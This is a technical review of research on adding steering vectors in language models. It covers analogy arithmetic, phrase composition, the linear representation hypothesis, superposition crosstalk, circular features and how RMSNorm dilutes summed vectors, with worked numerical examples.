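It is also unclear whether these matrices represent relations. They may only read out properties that an activation already contains, which is simpler than transforming one concept into another. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the matrix for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Several matrices scored above 70% on a relation they were not made for. For example, the matrices from capital cities to countries and from foods to countries both seem to extract a general "country" property. The matrix for a word's first letter even worked on superlatives, probably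 because "strongest" starts with the same token as "strong".

### Parallelograms in filtered activations

A closer counterpart to the king and queen test compares activations from the same layer. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, ran phrases such as "She travelled to Athens" through Llama 2 7B and took the activation at the last token. They then computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the nearest vector was the one for Beijing. With raw activations, 47% of such analogies were correct. The test was stricter than the usual word2vec test because the input words were eligible as answers, but easier because the candidates came only from the same category of words.

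Feucht and colleagues then filtered the activations using the model's attention heads. Each head's weights form a matrix that determines which information it copies from one token to another. Some heads mainly copy the meaning of a word, while others copy its exact tokens. Feucht and colleagues added the matrices of the 80 strongest meaning-copying heads and multiplied every activation by the result, which raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. On capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model was when prompted with five examples.

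The token-copying heads provided the better filter for coding − code + dance = dancing. Feucht and colleagues report about 80% accuracy with this filter, compared with about 30% for raw activations.

Filtering helps because the arithmetic also adds and subtracts irrelevant information. Suppose each word's vector has three entries: one for the region (0 for Greece, 2 for China), one for whether the word names a capital city, and one for the position of its first letter in the alphabet.

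| Word | Region | Capital | First letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Athens | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Beijing | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Athens − Greece + China | 2 | 1 | −3 |

The first two entries of the result match Beijing, but the letter entry is off by 5. Athens is 4.5 away from the result, so it is the closer match. Without the letter entry, the result would match Beijing exactly.

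The filter's matrix keeps all 4,096 dimensions, but accuracy barely changed when Feucht and colleagues kept only its 256 strongest directions. Those directions therefore contain most of the information needed for the analogies.

Some relations cannot form parallelograms under any such filter. For opposites, the offset from "possible" to "impossible" would have to equal the offset from "impossible" to "possible". Each offset is the negative of the other, so they can be equal only if both are zero.

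These results suggest that adding two steering vectors may have the intended effect on one part of the model but not on another. For example, an attention head that picks up only meaning could respond to the sum as intended, while a later layer could also respond to leftover information about spelling.

Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, also found arithmetic in only some directions. They gave six open models prompts with five worked examples of tasks such as naming antonyms or capitals. They reduced the activations to 30 principal components and tried to predict each answer's value on a component from a weighted sum of the question word's value and the value of the separator before the answer. On the best three fits for each model and task, the sum explained between 65% and 99% of the variance on average, compared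 with 1% or 2% when the answers were shuffled. But predicting single components is easier than identifying the answer, and Lee and Vijayan did not test whether the right word could be identified from the predicted values.

### Is a phrase the sum of its words?

Researchers can use phrases from natural text to test whether a model represents a combination roughly as the sum of its parts. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, collected 823,000 English phrases and split each into two parts. They ran each phrase and its parts separately through BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, then tried to predict the phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts.

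The best predictor was usually a weighted sum of the two parts plus a constant vector. In BERT, the weight was 20 for the right-hand part and 12 for the left-hand part. These weights are single numbers, so the rule is much closer to plain addition than Hernandez and colleagues' matrices are.

The predictions had very high cosine similarity to the real vectors, partly because activations in these models point in similar directions, so even unrelated phrases have similar vectors. After Liu and Neubig corrected for this by comparing with random phrases, the same rule still did best in most cases. They also had people rate how far the meanings of idioms and matched ordinary phrases follow from their parts. These ratings mostly did not correlate with how well the rule predicted the vectors, so additive vectors are a poor guide to whether a phrase's meaning follows from its parts.

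*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) found that plain addition also works well for models that turn a whole text into one vector. In models from Google and Mistral, "red" plus "ball" was closer to "red ball" than either word alone was, though "red-colored ball" was closer still.

Sums work less uniformly for pieces of words. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, used 3,432 words that six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters can read either whole or in two pieces, such as "limit" and "li" + "mit". They added the vectors of the two pieces, learned a rotation from these sums to the whole-word vectors, and tested it on 687 words left out of the fitting. Addition beat multiplication and absolute difference in every model, but the models fell into three groups:

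- In Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, the sums matched the whole words well even in late layers.
- In Falcon and Qwen2.5, the match was moderate and dropped near the end.
- In Llama 3 and 3.1, there was a moderate match at the embedding layer and almost none after it.

When the two pieces went through the model together, so that attention could combine them, the Llama models also showed a good match in their middle layers. This is limited evidence about steering, because a steered model does not apply the learned rotation. Without the rotation, a sum can be far from the word's own vector even if its position relative to other sums is right.

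*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compares the activations of twelve models from four families with their performance on three tasks. AddOne tests whether a model can judge if adding an adjective preserves an inference. For example, someone who set a new record has set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. PLANE includes cases such as a small elephant, which is an animal but not a small animal. CompComb tests whether a model can distinguish a trenchcoat, which is a coat, from a turncoat, which is not.

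Larger or instruction-tuned models often did worse, as these scores out of 100 show:

| Model | AddOne | CompComb |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 18.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 78.5 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 29.6 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.8 | 45.2 |

Dhar and colleagues found that simple tests on the activations beat chance across models and layers. For AddOne and PLANE, they trained a linear classifier to predict the right answer, and for CompComb they compared token vectors by cosine similarity. They conclude that the models encode the relevant information but don't reliably use it.

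Three models had the same AddOne score, 78.49, and five scored 33.33 on PLANE, which suggests that these models gave one answer to every question. The high AddOne scores may therefore not reflect any understanding of adjectives. The classifier could succeed by recognizing words such as "alleged", without combining adjective and noun. It also does not test whether the vector for a phrase is a sum.

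### From reading an analogy to causing a behavior

Feucht and colleagues' analogies and these phrase and subword tests all read activations without changing them. The capital vector that Merullo and colleagues found, by contrast, changes the model's output when added. Hernandez and colleagues also intervened, by using their affine maps in reverse. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they calculated which change to his activation would produce "guitar" according to the map:

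Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Here o′ is the last-layer activation for a guitarist, and in practice they used an approximate inverse that leaves out the weakest directions of W. Adding Δs gave the intended answer 81% of the time on average across relations, although the maps matched the model's ordinary answers only 59% of the time. So a vector can steer a model even where the linear description of its computation is incomplete. But each edit targets one particular change of answer, so this does not show that a general "plays the guitar" vector exists, or what two edits would do together.

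Lee and Vijayan used a cruder intervention, pushing the last token's activation along the three components where their sums fitted best. In three of four models, this changed the answer in at least 96% of trials, compared with 1% to 25% for equally large pushes along the worst-fitting components. In Gemma 3 27B, it changed the answer in only 9% of trials for products and companies. These components clearly affect the answer, but a changed answer need not be the one the arithmetic predicts.

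A vector that reliably causes the intended behavior may not reproduce what the model does naturally. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that in tasks where a model tracks a changing state, writing a different state into its activations made the model apply the next move to the new state, as if it had reached that state itself. In the function vector experiments, however, replacing the last token's activation with the exact one from a prompt with correct examples had almost no effect, and adding a function vector scaled down to the size of the natural change had almost none either. The function vectors that worked were therefore not simply restoring the model's usual activation for the task, so a parallelogram among natural activations may be a poor guide to what the same vectors do at the strength used for steering.

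## When is it meaningful to add two concept directions?

Researchers who add steering vectors usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent high-level concepts, such as the language of a text, as directions in activation space. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that this is really a family of hypotheses, and that evidence for one need not support another. Three of them bear on addition:

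- Changing a concept moves the activation by a roughly constant displacement, like the offset from "king" to "queen". A difference of means estimates this displacement.
- A linear probe can read the concept. The probe is a list of weights w, and its dot product with the activation, w·h, gives the concept's value.
- The activation is a baseline plus a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. A feature is any property the model represents, such as "is in French".

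### Steering vectors and probes

Steering vectors and probes change differently when the units of the activations change, although researchers often treat them as interchangeable because both are lists of numbers (4,096 of them for Llama 2 7B). Suppose activations have only two entries, the French steering vector is (2, 1) and the French probe is (1, 1). Adding the vector raises the probe's reading by 2 + 1 = 3. If we record the first entry in units a tenth the size, its values become ten times larger. The steering vector becomes (20, 1), but the probe must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. Adding the vector still raises the reading by 3, but the cosine between the vector and the probe falls from 0.95 to 0.15.

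Cosines and lengths therefore depend on a metric, which is a rule for measuring angles and distances, and none of the three hypotheses includes one. In real models, some angles can change without affecting the output. An attention head compares tokens through the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. Yao and colleagues note that in ordinary attention, one can transform all the queries by any invertible matrix and adjust the keys to keep the model's output exactly the same, even though the angles between keys change. This transformation doesn't change the residual stream, where most steering happens. Angles there may be more informative, but a researcher still has to justify the metric.

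Adding two vectors doesn't require a metric, since converting u + v to new units gives the same result as converting u and v separately and then adding. Balancing them does, because "equal amounts of French and brevity" usually means two vectors of equal length, and vectors that are equally long in one set of units can have different lengths in another. Panickssery and colleagues gave the vectors for different behaviors the same length, while Turner and colleagues left theirs unscaled, so a strength of 2 means different things in the two papers.

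### Why differences add and averages do not

Suppose the average activation is m for ordinary text, m + c for cheerful text and m + f for French text. Adding both the cheerful and French averages to an activation h that already contains m gives h + 2m + c + f, which includes m three times. The differences c and f don't contain m, so h + c + f includes it only once.

Adding the cheerful and French averages counts their shared part twice, which can cause a large error. If the shared part m is (10, 0, 0), the cheerful part c is (0, 1, 0) and the French part f is (0, 0, 1), cheerful French should be near (10, 1, 1), but the two averages add up to (20, 1, 1). Liu and Neubig found that even unrelated phrases have similar vectors, which suggests that the shared part is often large in real models too.

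What a weighted sum of activations represents depends on the total of its weights. In Athens − Greece + China, the weights are 1, −1 and 1, which total 1, so the result contains the shared mean once, as an activation should. In a difference of means, the weights total 0, so the shared mean cancels and the result is a displacement. When two raw activations are added, the weights total 2, so the sum contains the shared mean twice and is neither an activation nor a displacement.

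Subtraction removes only what the two sets of texts have in common. If we get a cheerfulness vector by comparing cheerful chat with an English encyclopedia, and a French vector by comparing French chat with the same encyclopedia, both vectors contain a component for chat. Their sum contains that component twice, even though both are proper displacements.

### Concepts that can vary freely

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives conditions under which a steering vector changes one concept without changing others. The theory covers the last layer's output, λ. The model stores a vector γ(y) for each word y and computes the word's logit as λ·γ(y).

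"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept by counterfactual pairs, pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if each can change without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). The change from English to French and the change from English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be changed to both French and Russian at once.

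The logit of "queen" minus that of "king" is

λ·[γ(queen) − γ(king)]

If the bracketed difference points in the same direction for every gender pair, that direction is a linear readout for gender. The vector that steers gender is generally different. It must have a positive dot product with the gender readout and a dot product of zero with the readout of every concept separable from gender. Park and colleagues prove that adding such a vector, at any strength, makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" and leaves the odds of "roi" against "king" unchanged.

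If u is the gender vector and v is the vector for French, then adding u + v moves the gender readout exactly as far as adding u alone, and the language readout exactly as far as adding v alone. A model that would have output "king" should then output "reine" instead. The theorem does not guarantee that a vector toward French and a vector toward Russian will keep their separate effects when added.

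Finding these steering vectors directly is hard, because it takes pairs of prompts that differ in the model's expectations about one concept only. Park and colleagues therefore introduce the causal inner product, a modified dot product under which the readouts of separable concepts are perpendicular. Under this metric, the readout and the steering vector for a concept are the same vector. They estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors:

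⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

This amounts to whitening, which rescales the space so that the word vectors vary equally in all directions. The estimate assumes that knowing whether a random vocabulary word is French tells you little about whether it is feminine. Even under this assumption, the metric is not unique, because one free number per dimension remains. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1.

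"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested its theory on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, 22 of them from the BATS analogy set. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the word pairs shared a direction much more than random pairs did. Most concepts were nearly perpendicular under the paper's metric, but similar concepts, such as the ten involving verbs, were not. After the prompt "Long live the", adding the gender vector at strength 0.4 made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. Adding the vector did not affect capitalization, since the odds of "King" against "king" stayed the same.

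Each of these experiments added a single vector, so they test for side effects. They added it after the last layer, where only the multiplication by the word vectors remains. Steering usually happens in a middle layer, and the theorem doesn't cover what the layers after it do.

### Parents, children and categories

The 2023 theory defines each concept only as a direction, so any positive multiple of the gender vector represents gender equally well. "Gender plus French" therefore doesn't specify a particular vector. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) defines a specific vector, not just a direction, for features such as "is an animal".

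"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" proves that if a perfect direction for "animal" exists, every animal word has the same dot product with it, and every other word has a dot product of zero. If "dog" had a larger dot product than "cat", steering the model toward animals would also favor "dog" over "cat". The shared dot product is then used as the length of the animal vector.

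Once concept vectors have definite lengths, the change from mammal to bird is the bird vector minus the mammal vector. The animal vector is perpendicular to this difference, because talking more about animals should not favor birds over mammals. The animal vector is also perpendicular to the mammal vector minus the animal vector.

The mammal vector therefore contains the whole animal vector, plus a perpendicular part for what is special about mammals. If animal is (2, 0) and mammal is (2, 1), their sum is (4, 1), which has twice as much "animal" as any animal word. Adding only the difference, (0, 1), turns animal into mammal. The same could happen with behaviors. A vector for polite refusal may contain most of a vector for politeness, in which case adding both would overdo the politeness.

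Mutually exclusive categories, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a shape called a polytope. Every point inside it is a weighted average of the corners, with weights that total 1. The average of bird and mammal lies halfway along the edge between them, like a word that could belong to either category. Their sum has weights that total 2, so it lies outside the polytope. Neither the average nor the sum represents something that is fully both a bird and a mammal.

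Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They used the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had enough words. They estimated each category's vector from some of its words and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of a category and 0 for other words. The held-out nouns scored near 1 and random words near 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the word vectors. Results for Llama-3-8B were largely the same.

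*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the result covers only the word vectors at the model's output, and only concepts that fit in one token, so it does not cover the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. The exact right angles may also be unnecessary. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a similar hierarchy from how often words appear near one another, without requiring concepts to be exactly perpendicular. In both word2vec and language models, the strongest principal components separate broad groups and weaker ones separate finer groups.

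### What does a right angle guarantee?

It is tempting to think that the effects of two steering vectors add because the vectors are perpendicular. But for a linear readout, as for an exactly affine map, the interaction term is zero at any angle, because w·(u + v) = w·u + w·v. The angle that matters is the one between v and the readout meant for u, because it determines whether v has a side effect on that readout. Take a readout w for French, a French vector u and a brevity vector v:

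| w | u | v | Cosine of u and v | w·u | w·v | w·(u + v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The effects add in every row. In the middle row, u and v are perpendicular, but the brevity vector still moves the French readout as much as the French vector does. In the last row, u and v are 45 degrees apart, but the brevity vector has no effect on the French readout. The cosine of u and v reliably predicts side effects only under a metric that matches steering vectors with readouts. The causal inner product is meant to provide that metric.

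Even if two concept directions are perpendicular, their effects may not add when a later part of the model reads them nonlinearly. Suppose that part computes the product of an activation's two entries, and the activation starts at (0, 0). Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) alone leaves the product at 0, but adding both raises it to 1, so the whole effect comes from the interaction between two perpendicular vectors. Nonlinear readouts are common in practice because layer normalization and feed-forward layers are both nonlinear.

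Near-perpendicular vectors are also poor evidence that a model has separated two concepts. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reran the 2024 experiments with emotion words and found joy nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They got the same pattern from five categories of random objects and from a random matrix used in place of the trained word vectors. Whitening pushes word vectors toward right angles, and random directions in high-dimensional spaces are already nearly perpendicular. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 1/45.

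Kiho Park, first author on both geometry papers, replied with a further control that split the words so that a category and its subcategory no longer shared training examples. The shuffled vectors were then no longer at right angles, but the real ones still were. This is decent evidence that the right angles reflect meaning as well as the effects of high dimensions, at least for hierarchies.

If v has a dot product of zero with a readout, adding v leaves that readout unchanged, whether the right angle came from training or from chance. The dispute over its origin therefore matters less for steering than it seems. But a right angle between two vectors doesn't show whether their concepts are compatible. If the vectors for joy and sadness are perpendicular, adding both should raise both readouts, even though one reply can hardly be joyful and sad at once.

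### How much do overlapping features interfere?

A space with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. Models seem to represent many more features than that, so some of the directions must overlap, which is called superposition. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes the activation for a text x as Az(x), where the matrix A has one column per feature and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present. The list may have a million entries, but it is sparse, meaning all but a few are zero.

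Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split the reading of a single feature into three parts. Let wᵢ be the readout for feature i, let dⱼ be the direction of feature j and xⱼ its strength, and let e be whatever part of the activation the features don't explain. Then

wᵢ·h = (wᵢ·dᵢ)xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·dⱼ)xⱼ + wᵢ·e

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the sum is crosstalk, the contribution of other features that happen to overlap with the readout.

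The typical cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is 1/√n, which is 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions. Suppose a feature is active with a strength of 1, along with 100 others of the same strength. Each of the others changes the reading along the first feature's direction by about 1/64. These changes have random signs and partly cancel, so the typical total crosstalk is √100 = 10 times one contribution, or 10/64 ≈ 0.16. That is small compared with the feature's own signal of 1, so the feature is still easy to read. With 1,000 other active features the crosstalk would be about 0.49, and with 4,096 it would be as large as the signal.

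This works because features are sparse, and an absent feature contributes nothing to a readout. If only 100 features are active at once, storing a million causes no more interference in a readout than storing a thousand. Choosing the directions carefully could hardly reduce their overlap below that of random directions. A lower bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that a million directions in 4,096 dimensions must have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.0156, almost exactly the 1/64 expected from random directions.

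Steering adds crosstalk of its own. A hundred nearly perpendicular features of strength 1 make an activation about 10 long. A steering vector of the same length, in a random direction, moves a typical unrelated readout by 10/64, as much as all 100 natural features combined. If crosstalk follows a bell curve and the model treats any reading above 0.5 as a feature that is present, the number of false readings climbs quickly:

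| Steering vectors added, each 10 long | Typical crosstalk | Absent features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| One | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| Two | 0.27 | 3.2% |

With a million stored features, a rate of 0.07% gives about 700 false readings, so a real model would need a stricter threshold or better-organized directions. But in this simplified picture, two strong vectors produce more than 40 times as many. Their crosstalk is also the same at every token where they are added, so it doesn't average out over a long reply as random noise might.

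A steering vector can also break the sparsity assumption by changing thousands of features slightly instead of a few features a lot. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, calculate how many dimensions a model needs for linear readouts to work on every combination of k active features. The number grows roughly with k², but only roughly with k for a slower nonlinear method that searches for the sparsest explanation. Adding a bias and a simple nonlinearity to each linear readout hardly helps. If a text activates 100 features and two steering vectors activate another 100 each, k triples, and guaranteeing that linear readouts work requires about nine times as many dimensions. The paper also shows that features can remain readable when their directions are highly correlated, which is another reason not to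 judge two vectors by the angle between them.

### When active features cancel

Shi and colleagues give a small example of what can go wrong when a model relies on features rarely occurring together. The model stores three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. It reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero.

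| Active features, each of strength 1 | Reading of each active feature | Reading of each inactive feature |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0 |
| Three | 0 | none are inactive |

When only one of the three features is present, it is read out perfectly. When two are present, each reads at half strength. When all three are present, their directions add up to zero, which is also the activation when no feature is present, so no readout can distinguish these two cases.

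Two features can share a single dimension if they point in opposite directions. When both are active, they cancel and neither can be detected. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, both appear together in only one text in 10,000, so this cancellation rarely raises the training loss. But a researcher who adds both vectors causes it every time.

Overlap between directions can also help. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in Wikipedia passages. Related words ended up with overlapping directions. "December" often occurs with "Christmas", so its presence helped the network reconstruct "Christmas" instead of adding noise. This effect was strongest when the network had few dimensions or when training penalized large weights.

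Such overlap helps a sum only if the two concepts usually occur together. If the combination was rare in training, the overlap may push the sum in the wrong direction, as Prieto and colleagues note for data with different correlations. This could make it harder to elicit unseen combinations such as eloquent mathematical prose, as Turner and colleagues hope to do.

The overlap between features may still be a smaller problem than a badly estimated vector. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) looked for ways to predict how well a difference-of-means vector would steer a model. They measured steerability as the change in logit difference per unit of strength. Across six models and 38 datasets, it had a correlation of 0.76 with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the two means divided by the total variance within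 the two sets.

To find out why, they built artificial activations from overlapping features, one of which was the target. The same ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated vector and the target's true direction, −0.33 with the number of other active features, and almost zero with the largest overlap between features. Steering therefore seems to work best when the estimated vector is close to the target's true direction.

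That conclusion is somewhat indirect, because the artificial data had no model to steer and the tests on real models added only one vector at a time. But errors in estimating each vector should carry over to the sum. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to the true direction has 36% of its squared length in other directions, and adding a second vector does not remove that part.

### Days of the week

Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. Engels and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Yao and colleagues cite this as a case where the model computes with a two-dimensional structure that no single direction can capture. The representation is still linear in one sense, because each circle lies in a plane that a linear map can pick out.

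Adding points on a circle gives strange results. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbors are about 51 degrees apart. The sum of Monday and Wednesday then points exactly toward Tuesday, with a length of 1.25. The sum of Monday and Thursday points midway between Tuesday and Wednesday, with a length of 0.45, and the sum of all seven days is zero.

Adding displacements also fails. The vector from Monday to Wednesday should mean "two days later", but adding it to Thursday gives a point 2.55 from the center whose nearest day by angle is still Thursday. The correct answer is Saturday, on the far side of the circle. Rotation works because turning by two days and then by three is the same as turning by five, from any starting day. The effects therefore combine by adding angles instead of vectors.

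Experiments by Prieto and colleagues suggest that such circles come from the data. Neighboring months appear in similar passages, and plotting the month words in the data along their two strongest principal components gives a circle, even before any network is trained. The networks then learned the same circle.

The same problem arises whenever the activations for a graded property lie along any curve, not just a circle, because the direction of "slightly more" depends on the current position. A difference of means gives only one direction, along the straight line between two averages. That direction may be accurate for small steps near the middle of the curve but lead away from the curve elsewhere. Two such vectors can each be correct for the original activation, but adding one can move the activation to a point where the other is wrong.

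### When one vector is already a sum

A difference-of-means vector may represent more than one concept. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) paired each activation for an answer to a biomedical question with a similar activation for a general instruction, and subtracted the general one. They trained a small sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these differences from 16 directions, using about four at a time. They then used a language model to assess how each direction affected the output.

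In Qwen2.5-7B, four distinct medical directions remained at layer 20 after filtering. They produced text about cell signaling and genes, treatments and procedures, research studies, and diseases and their complications. The ordinary difference-of-means direction mixed these topics, and its effect varied from prompt to prompt. In one group of replies, it added a mention of heavy traffic increasing fuel consumption.

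To measure this, Hiramatsu and colleagues asked a model to name the main concept that steering had introduced into each of 128 replies, and calculated how similar the names were. The average similarity was 0.21 for the difference of means and 0.33 for the four directions. In Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15, it was 0.18 for the difference of means and 0.46 for the two directions that remained. Some of the improvement came from the filtering, which selects directions with consistent effects. They claim only that the directions have distinguishable effects on the output, not that they are perpendicular.

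The components of a single vector can also work against each other. A vector that contrasted unsafe with safe replies contained components for declining a request, which may explain why it did not reliably have the effect expected from its name.

The division into parts is partly the researcher's choice. Hiramatsu and colleagues set the number of directions at 16. When they tried singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, the medical data from Llama yielded a direction for climate change. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* offers one way to limit this choice. It shows that if any feature is removed from a suitable set, some activation needs twice as many features to describe it. This result favors a particular number of features, but not necessarily the features a given autoencoder finds.

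When two steering vectors share a component, their sum contains it twice. If the medical vector consists of diseases plus research studies, and a vector for academic style consists of formal wording plus research studies, their sum contains diseases, formal wording and twice the research studies. A reply about a sore throat might cite one trial after another. Even if every readout were linear and the interaction term were zero, the result would not be the academic medical prose expected from the vectors' names.

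## What do normalization and nonlinear layers do to a sum?

Suppose a researcher adds a French vector u and a brevity vector v to the residual stream after layer 15 of a 32-layer model. The addition is exact, so any interaction between the vectors arises afterwards, in the remaining 17 layers, the normalization after the last layer or, if the researcher measures probabilities, the softmax.

### The path to the output

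Each layer updates an activation x twice:

y = x + Attention(Norm(x))

z = y + FeedForward(Norm(y))

The terms "x +" and "y +" are skip connections, which let the activation bypass the attention and feed-forward parts. If x contains u + v, z does too, so the skip connections carry the sum unchanged to the last layer.

The attention and feed-forward parts take a normalized copy of the activation as input, and their updates change when u + v is added. The total change at a later layer is therefore u + v plus the changes in all the updates in between. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) measured this total in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* for single vectors they had trained by reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the change one layer later was similar for every token, with a cosine of at least 0.8 to the average change. It became less uniform over the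 following layers, though the cosine stayed above 0.3, and then more uniform again near the end of the model.

The same vector can therefore cause somewhat different changes depending on the activation it joins. That matters for sums because the interaction term can also be written as

I(u,v) = [f(h+v+u) − f(h+v)] − [f(h+u) − f(h)]

The difference between the combined effect of u and v and the sum of their separate effects is the effect of u when v is already present, minus the effect of u alone. Adding v changes the activation that u is added to. If the effect of u depends heavily on that activation, the two effects are unlikely to add.

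### How normalization dilutes a sum

Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). For an activation x with d entries,

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √[(x₁² + … + x_d²) / d]

Here γ is a list of learned weights, one per entry, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. RMS(x) is the length of x divided by √d. Dividing x by RMS(x) gives every activation a length of √d, which is 64 for 4,096 entries. The weights then rescale the entries. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries first and adds a learned shift at the end.

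Because the length is fixed, a new vector can take up part of the normalized activation only at the expense of the rest. Suppose h has length L, each of n added vectors has length rL, and all of them are perpendicular to h and to one another. By Pythagoras, the sum has length L√(1 + n·r²). Normalization divides every part of the sum by this length, so each added vector's share of the normalized activation is

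r / √(1 + n·r²)

and the share of the original activation is 1 / √(1 + n·r²). These shares are lengths, so it is their squares that total 1. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of each added vector and the second is the share of the original activation.

| Length of each vector relative to h | One vector | Two vectors | Five vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10, 1.00 | 0.10, 0.99 | 0.10, 0.98 |
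| 0.5 | 0.45, 0.89 | 0.41, 0.82 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.41, 0.41 |

If the French and brevity vectors are each as long as h, adding the brevity vector reduces the French vector's share from 0.71 to 0.58. A readout that responds only to the French direction therefore has an interaction term of −0.13, which is 18% of the effect of French alone. The loss is about 9% for vectors half as long as h and 0.5% for vectors a tenth as long.

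Adding v shrinks the shares of u and h by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Suppose that with the French vector alone, the logit of "oui" is 2 above that of "yes", and that the brevity vector favors neither word. If the brevity vector acts only through the normalization after the last layer, adding it shrinks the gap to 1.63. "Oui" is still more likely, but its probability in a choice between the two words falls from 88% to 84%.

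*Chaos in reason* (2026) shows that RMSNorm removes the part of a small change that points along the activation x and divides the rest by RMS(x). Doubling the length of x therefore halves the change that the same added vector makes to the next layer's input. *Angular Steering* (2025) notes that activations tend to get longer from layer to layer. As they do, a vector carried by the skip connections will make up a shrinking share of later layers' input, unless updates from the layers in between reinforce it.

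Activations also get longer as models get larger, so raw strengths are not comparable between models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) avoids this by setting the strength as a fraction of the activation's length, which is r in the formula.

### Vectors that are not perpendicular

In general, the squared length of the sum is

|h|² + |u|² + |v|² + 2(h·u + h·v + u·v)

RMSNorm uses Euclidean length, so Euclidean angles between vectors matter here, even if another metric is better for comparing concepts. The next table shows how far the normalized activation extends in the direction of u, assuming that h, u and v have length 1 and that h is perpendicular to both u and v.

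| Cosine of u and v | u alone | v alone | Addition predicts | Both vectors | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.75 | −0.31 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| −0.5 | 0.71 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

Vectors that point in similar directions have a longer sum, so normalization shrinks them more, although each also adds to the other's reading. In the last row, h + u + v is not longer than h + u, and the interaction disappears. But v also cancels half of u's effect, so an exactly additive result may be useless to someone who wants both behaviors.

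A steering vector's effect also depends on its angle to h. A vector pointing the same way as h only makes the activation longer, so normalization removes its effect. A vector pointing partly against h can make the activation shorter, in which case normalization scales up everything else in it, including any second steering vector.

### Angle and length in steering experiments

Adding a vector to an activation changes the activation's direction and length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated these two effects in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

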